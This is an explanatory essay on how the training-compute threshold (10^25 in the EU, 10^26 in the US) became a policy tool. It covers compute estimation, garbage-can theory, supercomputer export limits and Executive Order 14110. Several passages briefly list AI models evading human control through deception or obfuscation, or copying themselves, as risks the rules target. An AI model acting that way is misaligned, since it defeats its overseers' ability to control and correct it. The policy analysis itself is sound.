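# How the training-compute threshold became the answer to many AI policy problems

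## What is a training-compute threshold, and what is the garbage-can idea?

A training-compute threshold is an amount of computation set in a law or policy. A developer that uses more than that amount to train an artificial-intelligence model takes on extra duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangerous abilities. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set one at 10^26. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but several American laws now use 10^26 to define a "frontier model", a term that generally means a model among the most capable of its time.

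Officials and advocates cited different worries at different times to support compute thresholds, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that evade human control, and foreign access to American technology. The garbage-can model, from organisational theory, is one account of how a single solution can come to serve many problems. *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) describes how people often have a solution before anyone has settled which problem it should solve, and match the two when an organisation has to make a decision. Judging whether this describes the compute threshold requires some understanding of how the number is calculated and what the theory claims.

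### Counting the operations

The models these laws cover are large sets of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a computer feeds the model text in tokens (each a word or part of one), checks how well the model predicts the next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It does this over billions or trillions of tokens. Nearly all the work is multiplications and additions, each of which is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP this process takes.

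Training compute is a total number of operations, not a speed, although chip makers use an almost identical abbreviation for speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled and a chip's performance to the car's speed. Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of each kind, since it also required companies to report computing clusters above a certain capacity per second.

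No meter records the total. Developers estimate it, and one way is to start from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, puts it between 20% and 60% for language models. Chips fall short of their peak because they wait for data from memory or other chips, and because some calculations have to happen in order. The study gives a peak close to 10^15 operations a second for the Nvidia H100, the main chip used in the 2023 and 2024 training runs. At 40% utilisation, its effective speed is 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so one chip completes about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in a hundred days (8.64 million seconds). Finishing a run of 10^26 operations in that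 time takes roughly 29,000 chips.

That figure depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. The run needs 58,000 chips at 20% utilisation and 19,000 at 60%. The number of chips also depends on the number format, because chips work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) and the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a set of recommendations from an industry association, both count every operation equally whatever its precision. A developer who moves from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can therefore cross the same threshold with about half the chips.

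The other way starts from the model and its data. For large language models it comes down to a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, from the research group Epoch AI, breaks this number down. Running a token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four more because it requires two calculations in each layer, each about as large as the forward one.

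OpenAI's GPT-3 is a convenient test because *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives both inputs, 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Six times 1.75 × 10^11 times 3 × 10^11 is 3.15 × 10^23. A table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23 for the same model. GPT-3's training compute was therefore about 1/30 of the EU threshold and about 1/300 of the American one.

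Different methods of estimating training compute usually give similar totals. For Apertus 70B, an open Swiss model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the short formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 operations, while the developers' more detailed count in *Apertus* (2025) is 6.74 × 10^24. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10^25 from the formula with 4.06 × 10^25 from a calculation that allows for very long training texts. They report that even when an outsider has to guess some of the inputs, the hardware method and the formula differ by at most a factor of two. The table below converts each total into the number of H100s needed to reach it in 100 days, with each running at 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

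| Model or legal line | Training compute (FLOP) | H100 chips for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.15 × 10^23 | 91 |
| Apertus 70B | 6.74 × 10^24 | 1,950 |
| EU AI Act line | 10^25 | 2,900 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.06 × 10^25 | 11,700 |
| Executive Order 14110 line | 10^26 | 29,000 |

An estimate of training compute that is off by a factor of two could put a model near a threshold on the wrong side of it, though the error makes no difference for GPT-3. The European Commission allows developers an error margin of 30%, so a company that reports 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the 10^25 threshold.

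The formula is also easy to misapply to mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. Only those active parameters belong in the calculation. Trinity Large, listed in a table in *ÜberWeb* (2026), has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and its developers trained it on 17 trillion tokens. The correct estimate is 1.3 × 10^24. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25, which is well above the EU line.

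Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the current guide to its database, recommends counting operations wherever the details are public, because the hardware method usually involves a guess about utilisation. But Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators. A company can report chip numbers and running times without disclosing its model's design, and the firm that rents out the chips may be able to confirm them. However, a developer can calculate the operation count before training starts, which suits a rule that requires advance notice.

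Deciding which computation to count is harder than adding it up. The preamble to the AI Act calls for a cumulative total that includes pre-training (the large initial run), later fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model. Under the European Commission's interpretation, if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Compute used for evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of a stronger "parent" model from which the new one learns does not. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. In 2024, they put fine-tuning at around 1% of pre-training compute, with 14% as the largest case they knew of, and noted that downstream companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly. A model near a threshold can fall on either side of it, depending on which definition a regulator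 uses.

### What the line does in law

A developer whose model crosses a training-compute threshold takes on legal duties. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Executive Order 14110 imposed lighter duties, requiring companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations, describe how they protected the finished model, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

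A model can cross the threshold without anyone showing that it is dangerous. Two models trained with 9 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 operations may be indistinguishable in use, yet only the second brings its maker under the EU's systemic-risk rules. Heim and Koessler defend the threshold as an initial filter that picks out models for a closer look. Later tests are used to decide what, if anything, the developer has to fix. They concede that compute is a crude proxy for what a model can do and an even cruder one for the harm it might cause. But a regulator can get the number early and cheaply, and outsiders can check it, whereas test results and user numbers are available only after the model exists. The argument assumes that more compute generally makes a model more capable, and evidence can weaken that assumption.

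*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also concludes that a threshold should prompt scrutiny and not be an end in itself. Erben and colleagues agree, and suggest aiming the filter at the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Lennart Heim is an author of both the 2024 paper and the 2025 study for the Commission's research centre, so agreement between the two counts for less than agreement between separate teams.

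A training-compute threshold can serve as a prohibition as well as a filter. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a proposal for an international ban on all training above 10^24 FLOP. A threshold on training leaves out the computation a model later uses to answer people's requests. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither the AI Act nor the revoked American order attached any duty to that later computation.

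### Decisions in an organised anarchy

Cohen and colleagues drew mainly on seven studies of decision-making in universities, which they described as organised anarchies. The members of an organised anarchy have no consistent set of goals and often discover what they want by acting. They do not understand well how their organisation works and get by on trial and error. The paper calls this "unclear technology", where "technology" means the organisation's way of working, not machines. Members also drift in and out of decisions, so the group that decides a matter in spring may not be the group that took it up in autumn.

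AI policy has some of these features. Legislators want AI to be safe but don't agree on which harms they mean, few can say with confidence which rule would prevent which harm, and the officials, companies and academics involved change from one bill to the next. But a legislature has committees, votes and drafting rules that a faculty meeting lacks. The 1972 paper allows for this, since it claims that the description fits any organisation partly, and part of the time.

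In such a setting, the paper argues, problems, solutions, participants and choice opportunities arrive more or less independently of one another. Problems are whatever people inside or outside the organisation want someone to attend to. Solutions are somebody's product, and they may exist before anyone needs them. The paper's example is the computer, "an answer actively looking for a question", whose sellers and enthusiasts look for tasks it could do. Participants have limited time and other demands on it. Choice opportunities are occasions when people expect the organisation to make a decision, such as when there is a contract to sign, a post to fill or, in AI policy, a bill or a negotiating deadline. Each choice opportunity is a garbage can into which participants throw whichever problems and solutions they have to hand, and the outcome depends on what is in the can at the time.

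A decision can then come about in three ways. Suppose a parliamentary committee has to finish an AI bill before the session ends. In *resolution*, the kind of decision-making that textbooks tend to assume, the committee works on a problem until it has an answer, by deciding which harm worries it most and finding a rule that reduces it. In *oversight*, as Cohen and colleagues call it, the committee quickly passes a ready-made text while the awkward questions are being debated elsewhere. In *flight*, the committee is stuck for months on a dispute, such as who should pay when an AI system causes damage, until the dispute moves to a different bill. The committee can then finish its own bill, though the dispute remains unsolved.

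The three researchers wrote a computer simulation to see how often each would happen. Each run lasted 20 time periods and had 10 choices, 20 problems and 10 decision-makers with a fixed supply of energy. A choice was made once decision-makers had put enough energy into it to solve every problem then attached to it. In each period, decision-makers and problems moved to whichever open choice looked closest to completion. The researchers varied the workload, the spread of energy among decision-makers, and the rules on who and what could reach which choice, across 324 runs.

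On average, the simulated organisations made nine in ten choices but left 12.3 of the 20 problems unsolved. Only 40% of choices resolved a problem. That share fell to 26% when any problem could be attached to any choice, and rose to 58% when each problem could be attached to only one. In the runs with a hierarchy, 86% of the important choices that came up early were made by oversight or flight.

These results show what follows from the model's assumptions and do not prove anything about any real parliament. They also cover only part of the theory. The program represents the stream of solutions as a single coefficient, 0.6, which scales how much of everyone's energy becomes useful work, so it never matches a particular solution to a particular problem. The idea that matters most for compute thresholds is that people attach a ready answer to one question after another. That idea appears in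 the paper's prose and examples, but the simulation did not test it.

### Kingdon's version for government

The political scientist John Kingdon applied the idea to US federal policymaking in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based largely on interviews with people who worked on federal health and transport policy. He remarked that the garbage-can model looked a lot like the federal government. His version has three streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem because an accident, a crisis or a bad statistic draws attention to it. In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities and think tanks circulate, criticise and revise proposals, often for years. The political stream consists of elections, changes of administration, the public mood and pressure from organised interests.

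The three streams mostly run separately. Now and then a policy window opens, for instance because a crisis breaks, a new president takes office or an existing law comes up for renewal. Advocates whom Kingdon calls policy entrepreneurs then couple the streams by presenting their proposal as the answer to the problem of the day while politicians are willing to act. Windows close quickly, so a ready-made proposal has a large advantage over one that still has to be written.

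Levine's essay *In defense of institutions as “garbage cans”* retells Kingdon's best-known illustration, which is mass transit. Supporters of federal money for urban transit first argued that it would relieve traffic, later that it would cut pollution, and then that it would reduce dependence on foreign oil, while the buses and subways stayed the same. One of them told Kingdon that the question each year was "What's hot this year that I can hang this on?"

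Kingdon's policy stream is more orderly than the 1972 garbage-can model. Proposals survive in it partly because specialists find them workable, affordable and acceptable, so those still around when a policy window opens have usually passed some test of quality. The compute threshold's long circulation among experts may therefore be a sign of merit as much as of persistence. Levine goes further and thinks it is healthy for an institution to have many advocates who stay loyal to their proposals while changing their arguments, provided that others judge those arguments critically. Several of those arguments may hold at once, as transit may well both relieve traffic and cut pollution. A garbage-can history would not by itself make the threshold a bad rule.

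### Three signs to look for

Critics complain that the garbage-can model can be stretched to fit almost any outcome, so anyone who applies it to the compute threshold should say beforehand what evidence would count for or against it. Three signs are the most useful for judging whether the model fits.

The first sign is that the solution circulated before anyone had specified the problem. In that case, early proposals for a threshold would refer to powerful AI in general, and a definite list of harms would come later. This order is easy to over-interpret, because useful tools often exist before their best use, and adopting an existing tool for a new problem can be sensible. The order matters less than whether drafters, once they had a harm in mind, compared the threshold with other ways of dealing with it.

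Another sign of a garbage-can process would be the same solution being attached to different problems, as with mass transit. The problems have to be truly different, because if biological weapons and cyberattacks are both dangers that grow with a model's general ability, it makes sense to use one filter for both. The threshold's value is also evidence, since people who fit a tool to a task usually adjust its settings. Executive Order 14110 made one such adjustment, setting the threshold for models trained mainly on biological data at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold of 10^26. The garbage-can explanation becomes more plausible when drafters with quite different aims copy 10^26 unchanged.

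Last, deadlines should explain adoption better than the threshold's fit to the problem does. Most laws pass near a deadline, so that alone is weak evidence, and comparisons are more useful. It would support the theory if a body rejected or ignored the threshold in a quiet year and later adopted it under time pressure, with no new evidence in between about how well compute tracks the harm. It would count against the theory if legislators facing a deadline dropped the threshold because it suited their problem badly, or if a regulator with no deadline chose it after weighing the alternatives.

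## Where did the threshold come from before any AI law used it?

The United States limited exports of fast computers for decades before anyone proposed a compute threshold for AI. Officials feared that rival governments would use American supercomputers to design weapons, and to simulate nuclear explosions so that they could run fewer real tests and hide their progress. In 1984 the US and Japan, the two main producers, agreed to coordinate their supercomputer exports. By 1992 the Commerce Department required a licence to export any computer faster than 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

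### The supercomputer limits

MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, is a computer's speed as calculated from its design. In *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a briefing for Congress, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) traced how the government kept raising the limit. From 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies could buy freely, while Iran and North Korea could buy almost nothing. The limits in the table from 1996 onwards are for the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

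| Decision | Licence needed above |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian |
| July 1999 | 6,500 MTOPS for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new measure) |

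The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year, because ordinary machines kept reaching it. Most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 limits, exporters would have needed a licence to sell many of them to a civilian in Moscow.

Officials came to set each limit by looking at what manufacturers were about to sell. In August 2000 they expected eight-processor computers running at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so they set the limit at 28,000. The 2002 limit of 190,000 was the speed of a popular 32-processor server.

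A 1998 law required the president to justify every increase in the limit to Congress. The justification had to cover whether foreign firms already sold such machines, what military uses the faster machines would have, and how those uses would affect American security. In *Export Controls* (2000), auditors at what is now the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the August 2000 justification covered only 22 of 172 known military uses and did not assess how any of them would affect security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) made a similar criticism of the justification for raising the limit to 190,000, which again concentrated on which computers were available. The limit was meant to identify militarily dangerous computers, but it had come to be set just above the next popular model.

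GAO also had two technical objections. First, buyers could link many unrestricted computers into a cluster. Clusters of readily available parts had already reached about 70,000 MTOPS when the limit for a single machine was 28,000, and a research centre in India had built one. Running a cluster was harder than building it, since without a vendor's software the staff had to schedule the work by hand. Second, GAO called MTOPS itself "outdated and invalid". The measure depended almost entirely on the processor's clock rate and ignored the speed of memory and of the connections between parts, so a computer's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two.

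The measure stayed in use for years after a 1995 Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments judged it a poor benchmark. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the controls, but the 1998 law required him to keep them. In 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the relevant part of that law. Defenders of the measure argued that an imperfect benchmark was better than none.

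The replacement came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only 64-bit floating-point operations and weights them by type of processor:

adjusted peak performance = 0.9 × peak speed of vector processors + 0.3 × peak speed of other processors

Vector processors apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and officials considered them the most valuable for national-security work. The measure therefore gave their speed more weight. A vector machine reached the limit of 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second at an actual speed of about 0.83 trillion, and an ordinary cluster reached it at 2.5 trillion. Officials drew on tests by the Defense and Energy Departments to fit the measure to its purpose. Still, the auditors concluded in GAO's *President's Justification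 of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) that the president's report had not fully met the legal requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security raised the limit again in its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016).

A training-compute threshold avoids the clustering problem because it adds up the operations of all the chips used to train a model. Like the old limits, it is only a proxy for danger.

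### From measuring progress to monitoring it

Training compute entered AI policy as a measure of progress. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. It focused on compute because algorithms and data are hard to track, while compute is "unusually quantifiable". It also argued that the total compute used to train a single model was the figure most likely to show how powerful the best models were. Regulators would later rely on both the measurability of compute and its link to capability.

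Their estimates can be converted to total operations, the unit used in the later thresholds. AlexNet, the image-recognition model that started the trend, took about 5 × 10^17 operations, so a 300,000-fold increase means the largest run used about 1.5 × 10^23. If growth had continued at the rate they reported, roughly tenfold a year, the largest runs would have passed 10^26 by late 2020, but GPT-3, one of the largest models of that year, used about 3 × 10^23. Heim and Koessler later put the growth since 2010 at about fourfold a year.

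The OpenAI researchers wanted policymakers to prepare for much more capable systems, but they did not propose a legal limit. In 2019 they added a specific request for more public funding of academic research, because universities could no longer afford some kinds of experiment.

Two months earlier, Tim Hwang's *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had come closer to regulation. Hwang, a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, was worried about mass surveillance, job losses and conflict between the US and China. He argued that governments could address these problems through hardware, which he called a "tangible point of control", because chip production is more centralised than software or data, easier to monitor and harder to move out of reach. He listed export controls, industrial policy and technical standards as tools, and applied them to chips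 and factories. He did not suggest treating models differently based on the compute used to train them, and he warned that new methods might reduce the need for compute.

Three years later, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that facial recognition, deepfakes and biased systems had taken governments by surprise because officials had no regular source of information about AI. They wanted governments to track many indicators, including research papers, benchmark scores, datasets, funding and compute. Officials would estimate compute from published papers, and could use it to see which laboratories could run large experiments and how much money academic researchers needed. Whittlestone and Clark expressly did not want governments to have privileged access to companies' internal information. Current proposals for monitoring go much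 further. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments require companies to report their models' capabilities and their stockpiles of hardware, so that officials know when to restrain development.

### Inspections, a pause and licences

Proposals to regulate individual training runs came in quick succession in 2023. In March, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind language model, set out how an inspector could check what a developer had trained. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, wanted governments to be able to enforce rules on domestic companies and verify that other countries were keeping to a future agreement. He based his proposal on nuclear inspection. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on inspectors to tell the difference. AI chips pose a similar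 problem, because a data centre training a useful model looks the same from the outside as one training a model for criminals.

Shavit's scheme has three parts. First, software built into each AI chip occasionally saves a copy of the part of the model held in the chip's memory, and the developer keeps a transcript of the training run, including the data and settings. Second, an inspector examines a random sample of chips and checks that training again from the transcript would reproduce the saved copies. Third, the countries that make the chips track where they go, so nobody can train a model on a secret stockpile. Shavit acknowledged that the system could miss smaller runs, since companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips without the necessary security features.

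He thought inspectors could check not only total training compute but also the kind of training data, the share of training done by reinforcement learning, and the finished model's test scores. He gave an example of a rule that combined these checks, under which a model that had used more than X operations to learn to write code by reinforcement learning could not exceed a certain score on chosen tests. He did not give a value for X. He wrote that researchers could not yet reliably predict a model's abilities from its compute, and that working out how to choose such thresholds was a task for later research.

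The same month, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems "more powerful than GPT-4". Its drafters feared that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody could understand or control. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week earlier without disclosing its training compute, so outsiders could only guess how many operations it took to train. The letter also called on governments to track large pools of computing power.

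On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain scale of capability. He said that an amount of compute would be the easiest way to define that line, though it would have to change as algorithms improved. He would have preferred to define it by what a model could do, such as helping to create new biological agents, but he thought that would be harder. Christina Montgomery of IBM, testifying beside him, urged the senators to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

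### Why 10^26?

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues proposed a number for the training-compute threshold. They argued that a new model may have dangerous abilities its developer did not expect, that safeguards are difficult to maintain once the model is in wide use, and that copies spread quickly if someone steals or publishes it. They concluded that regulation had to begin during development, before anyone could test the finished model. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting for developers, and a body with enforcement powers, possibly including licensing.

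"Frontier AI Regulation" gave four examples of sufficiently dangerous abilities: helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, carrying out very damaging cyberattacks, and evading human control. A regulator cannot check an unfinished model for these abilities, so the paper suggested basing the legal definition on training compute, which a developer would know in advance.

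The figure of 10^26 appears in an appendix on possible definitions, which makes no definite recommendation. The appendix uses the figure twice, each time as an illustration. One passage gives training with more than 10^26 operations as an example of a test for whether a model might be dangerous. The other suggests a blanket exemption for models below "(say)" 10^26, so that small companies and universities would know that the rules did not apply to them. The exemption rests on a much weaker claim, because it requires only that models below the line are very unlikely to be dangerous and implies nothing about the models above it.

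Compute appealed to Anderljung and colleagues largely for the reasons that Heim and Koessler would later give, and also because a developer who can buy that much of it can probably afford to comply with the rules. The only support they gave for the particular figure was a note estimating that a run of 10^26 operations would cost nearly $100 million or more in compute alone, which works out to about 10^18 operations per dollar. They did not calculate how much training a model would need before it could help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid, and nobody then had the evidence to do so. They believed that no general-purpose model had yet shown sufficiently dangerous abilities and that the next generation might. A threshold above the models of the day fits that belief, but 5 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26 would have fit it too, so 10^26 looks like a convenient round number.

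The paper compared compute with other definitions. An expert regulator could keep a list of dangerous abilities, but the list might be too rigid for a fast-moving technology or grow until it overburdened developers. The rules could instead cover any model expected to outperform the best model already shown to be safe. That would keep up with progress, but regulators would need sensitive information to judge whether a change in design or data made a new model riskier. It found none of the options fully satisfying.

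They also pointed out two weaknesses in a compute threshold. First, as algorithms improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so they suggested a formula that would lower the threshold over time, much as some laws adjust sums of money for inflation. Supercomputer regulators, by contrast, had spent a decade raising their limit. Second, a developer could publish a model trained with slightly less than the threshold, and someone else could continue the training past it. As a possible remedy, they suggested minimal requirements for openly released models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold (10^25 or 10^24 operations).

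### Who carried the idea

By autumn 2023, people had linked compute to many problems: research costs, surveillance and unemployment, uninformed governments, arms control, a runaway race between laboratories, and the licensing of dangerous models. Although this looks like the first two signs of a garbage-can process, early circulation and changing problems, the earlier authors proposed different solutions. Hwang wanted to influence the supply of chips, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted statistics. The idea of attaching legal duties to a model because of its training compute became prominent only in 2023. By that autumn the measurement was five years old, but people had proposed the threshold only a few months earlier, with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control already in mind.

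The group discussing the threshold was small. In their 2024 review, Heim and Koessler named only four papers that treated compute as a point of control for AI and suggested training-compute thresholds. Heim was an author of three, and Anderljung and colleagues, who wrote the fourth, thanked him for his comments.

Several people worked on more than one stage of the idea. Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Girish Sastry co-wrote the 2018 analysis, according to a reading list from 80,000 Hours' *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, an interview with one of the OpenAI researchers. Amodei and Clark later co-founded Anthropic, a rival AI company, and Clark was working there when he and Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge wrote the 2021 paper. By 2023 Whittlestone had moved to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and was one of the main contributors to *Frontier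 AI Regulation*. Shavit, then a contractor for OpenAI, also contributed.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest case for using compute in policy. It came out in February 2024, but Shavit was already citing the work in March 2023, so specialists knew of it almost a year before the public did. Six of its 19 authors had also co-written *Frontier AI Regulation*, and another, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had signed the pause letter.

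Two think tanks brought the subject to Washington. *AI and Compute*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, examined the trend OpenAI had described and reused OpenAI's title. *Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 authors, two of them from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). In a later CNAS report on trends in AI, the author thanked Amodei, Hernandez, Anderljung and Heim, and hoped to bring the work of the research group Epoch to more policymakers. *Frontier AI Regulation* was also co-written by Kevin Wolf, a lawyer who had run export controls at the Commerce Department under President Obama. He is the clearest personal link between the AI proposals and the older system of computer export licences.

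Authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*, and all three firms had an interest in how a law would define a frontier model. The paper warns that private-sector expertise can bias regulation in favour of industry. It also notes that contributors need not agree with every claim in it. By 2024 one contributor, Sara Hooker of the AI company Cohere, was openly questioning whether compute was a good proxy for risk.

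The list of names shows a short route from an illustrative figure to government, but it doesn't show whether this small network adopted the idea because its members persuaded one another or because the idea was good. Executive Order 14110 followed in October 2023, less than four months after the July paper, and contained what *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes as the first compute threshold in force. The order used the same figure of 10^26. It included three of the July paper's four examples of dangerous abilities, leaving out disinformation, and both texts describe models that evade human control by "deception" and "obfuscation".

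## How did 10^26 enter US federal policy and spread to trade and investment rules?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. Its 36 pages cover subjects including discrimination, jobs, privacy and the government's own use of AI. The compute thresholds take up only a few lines of section 4.2. Biden presented them as a stopgap, but Commerce Department officials never replaced the main one, 10^26 operations. Over the fifteen months after the order, Commerce and Treasury officials also used training compute in policies on foreign hackers, military supplies, investment in China and the export of AI models.

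### The thresholds in the order

Biden's order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and useful in many contexts, that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model counts even if it has safeguards to keep users from its dangerous abilities.

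A company could not tell from this wording whether an unfinished model qualified. Biden therefore told the Commerce Secretary to define technical conditions, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the reporting duties applied to:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations;
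- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations;
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, and network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second.

Biological sequence data records the order of the building blocks in DNA, RNA or proteins. The executive order defines 33 terms, but not "biological sequence data" or "primarily". The biological threshold also fits badly with the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. A model trained only on protein sequences would not meet that definition, because it has not learned from broad data and is not useful in many contexts. Yet the interim rule covered "any model" above 10^23. The order gives no reason for choosing that figure or for setting it a thousand times lower than the general threshold.

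The cluster threshold is a speed of 10^20 operations a second, at which a cluster would complete 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 50,000 if officials count 8-bit operations, which the order does not rule out. A company can train a model with 10^26 operations in a hundred days on about 29,000 H100s, so it could cross the model threshold without having to report its cluster.

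Companies above the model threshold had to report their current and planned training, who owned the finished model's parameters, and how they protected the training and the parameters from theft. They also had to report red-teaming results. Until government testing guidance was ready, these were the results of any tests the company had run on whether the model made biological weapons easier to obtain, found and exploited software flaws, influenced real or virtual events, or could copy itself. The section gave officials no power to stop a training run or block a release.

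Congress had passed no law on such models, so Biden needed an existing statute that let him demand information from private companies. He chose the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make sure American industry can supply the armed forces. The stated purpose of the reports was therefore to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, contrasted this Cold War law with the broad social concerns it saw behind the order, such as algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs. The contrast is fair for the order as a whole but weaker for section 4.2, because weapons and cyberattacks are closer to national defence.

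### Why the threshold sat just above GPT-4

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the best-known model at the time, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. The order's threshold was about five times that. Heim and Koessler reported that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing fourfold a year, a rate that would close the gap in about 14 months.

The order does not explain why 10^26 was chosen, but an earlier agreement suggests a reason. In July 2023 the White House persuaded seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to make voluntary safety commitments covering models more powerful than any then released, with GPT-4 named as an example of a released model. A legal duty needed a test that was easier to check than "more powerful", and 10^26 covered roughly the same models. If officials reasoned this way, they decided which models to cover and then looked for a figure,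 which is the reverse of a garbage-can process. However, they could have picked other figures above GPT-4's training compute, and 10^26 was already in the appendix to *Frontier AI Regulation*.

The threshold was also easy to accept because it was higher than the compute used to train any existing model, so no company had to report on a product it was already selling. But the threshold was fixed, unlike the old supercomputer limits, so the next generation of models would cross it.

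Epoch AI estimates that the first released model above 10^26 was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order. As far as outsiders can tell, nobody released a model above the threshold while the order was in force, though the duty to report planned and current training would have applied before a model's release.

By contrast, at least one model had already passed the biological threshold. Epoch AI estimated that training xTrimoPGLM, a protein model published in July 2023 by the Chinese company BioMap and Tsinghua University, took about 6 × 10^23 operations, six times the threshold.

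### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

Section 4.2 used training compute for a second purpose under a different law. It required American cloud companies to report to the Commerce Department whenever a foreign customer rented their computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Biden relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict foreign transactions during a declared emergency. He used the emergency that President Obama had declared over cyberattacks in 2015. In his notice to Congress, *House Document 118-75*, Biden described foreign cyber activity as a continuing threat to national security and the economy.

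Under the interim threshold, these reports were required only if training the model took more than 10^26 operations and the customer used a cluster that met the 10^20 threshold. A foreign company that rented 29,000 H100s for a hundred days would have met the first condition but not the second, so its cloud provider would not have had to report the training. An American company doing the same training would have had to report it, because the general rule applied to any model above 10^26.

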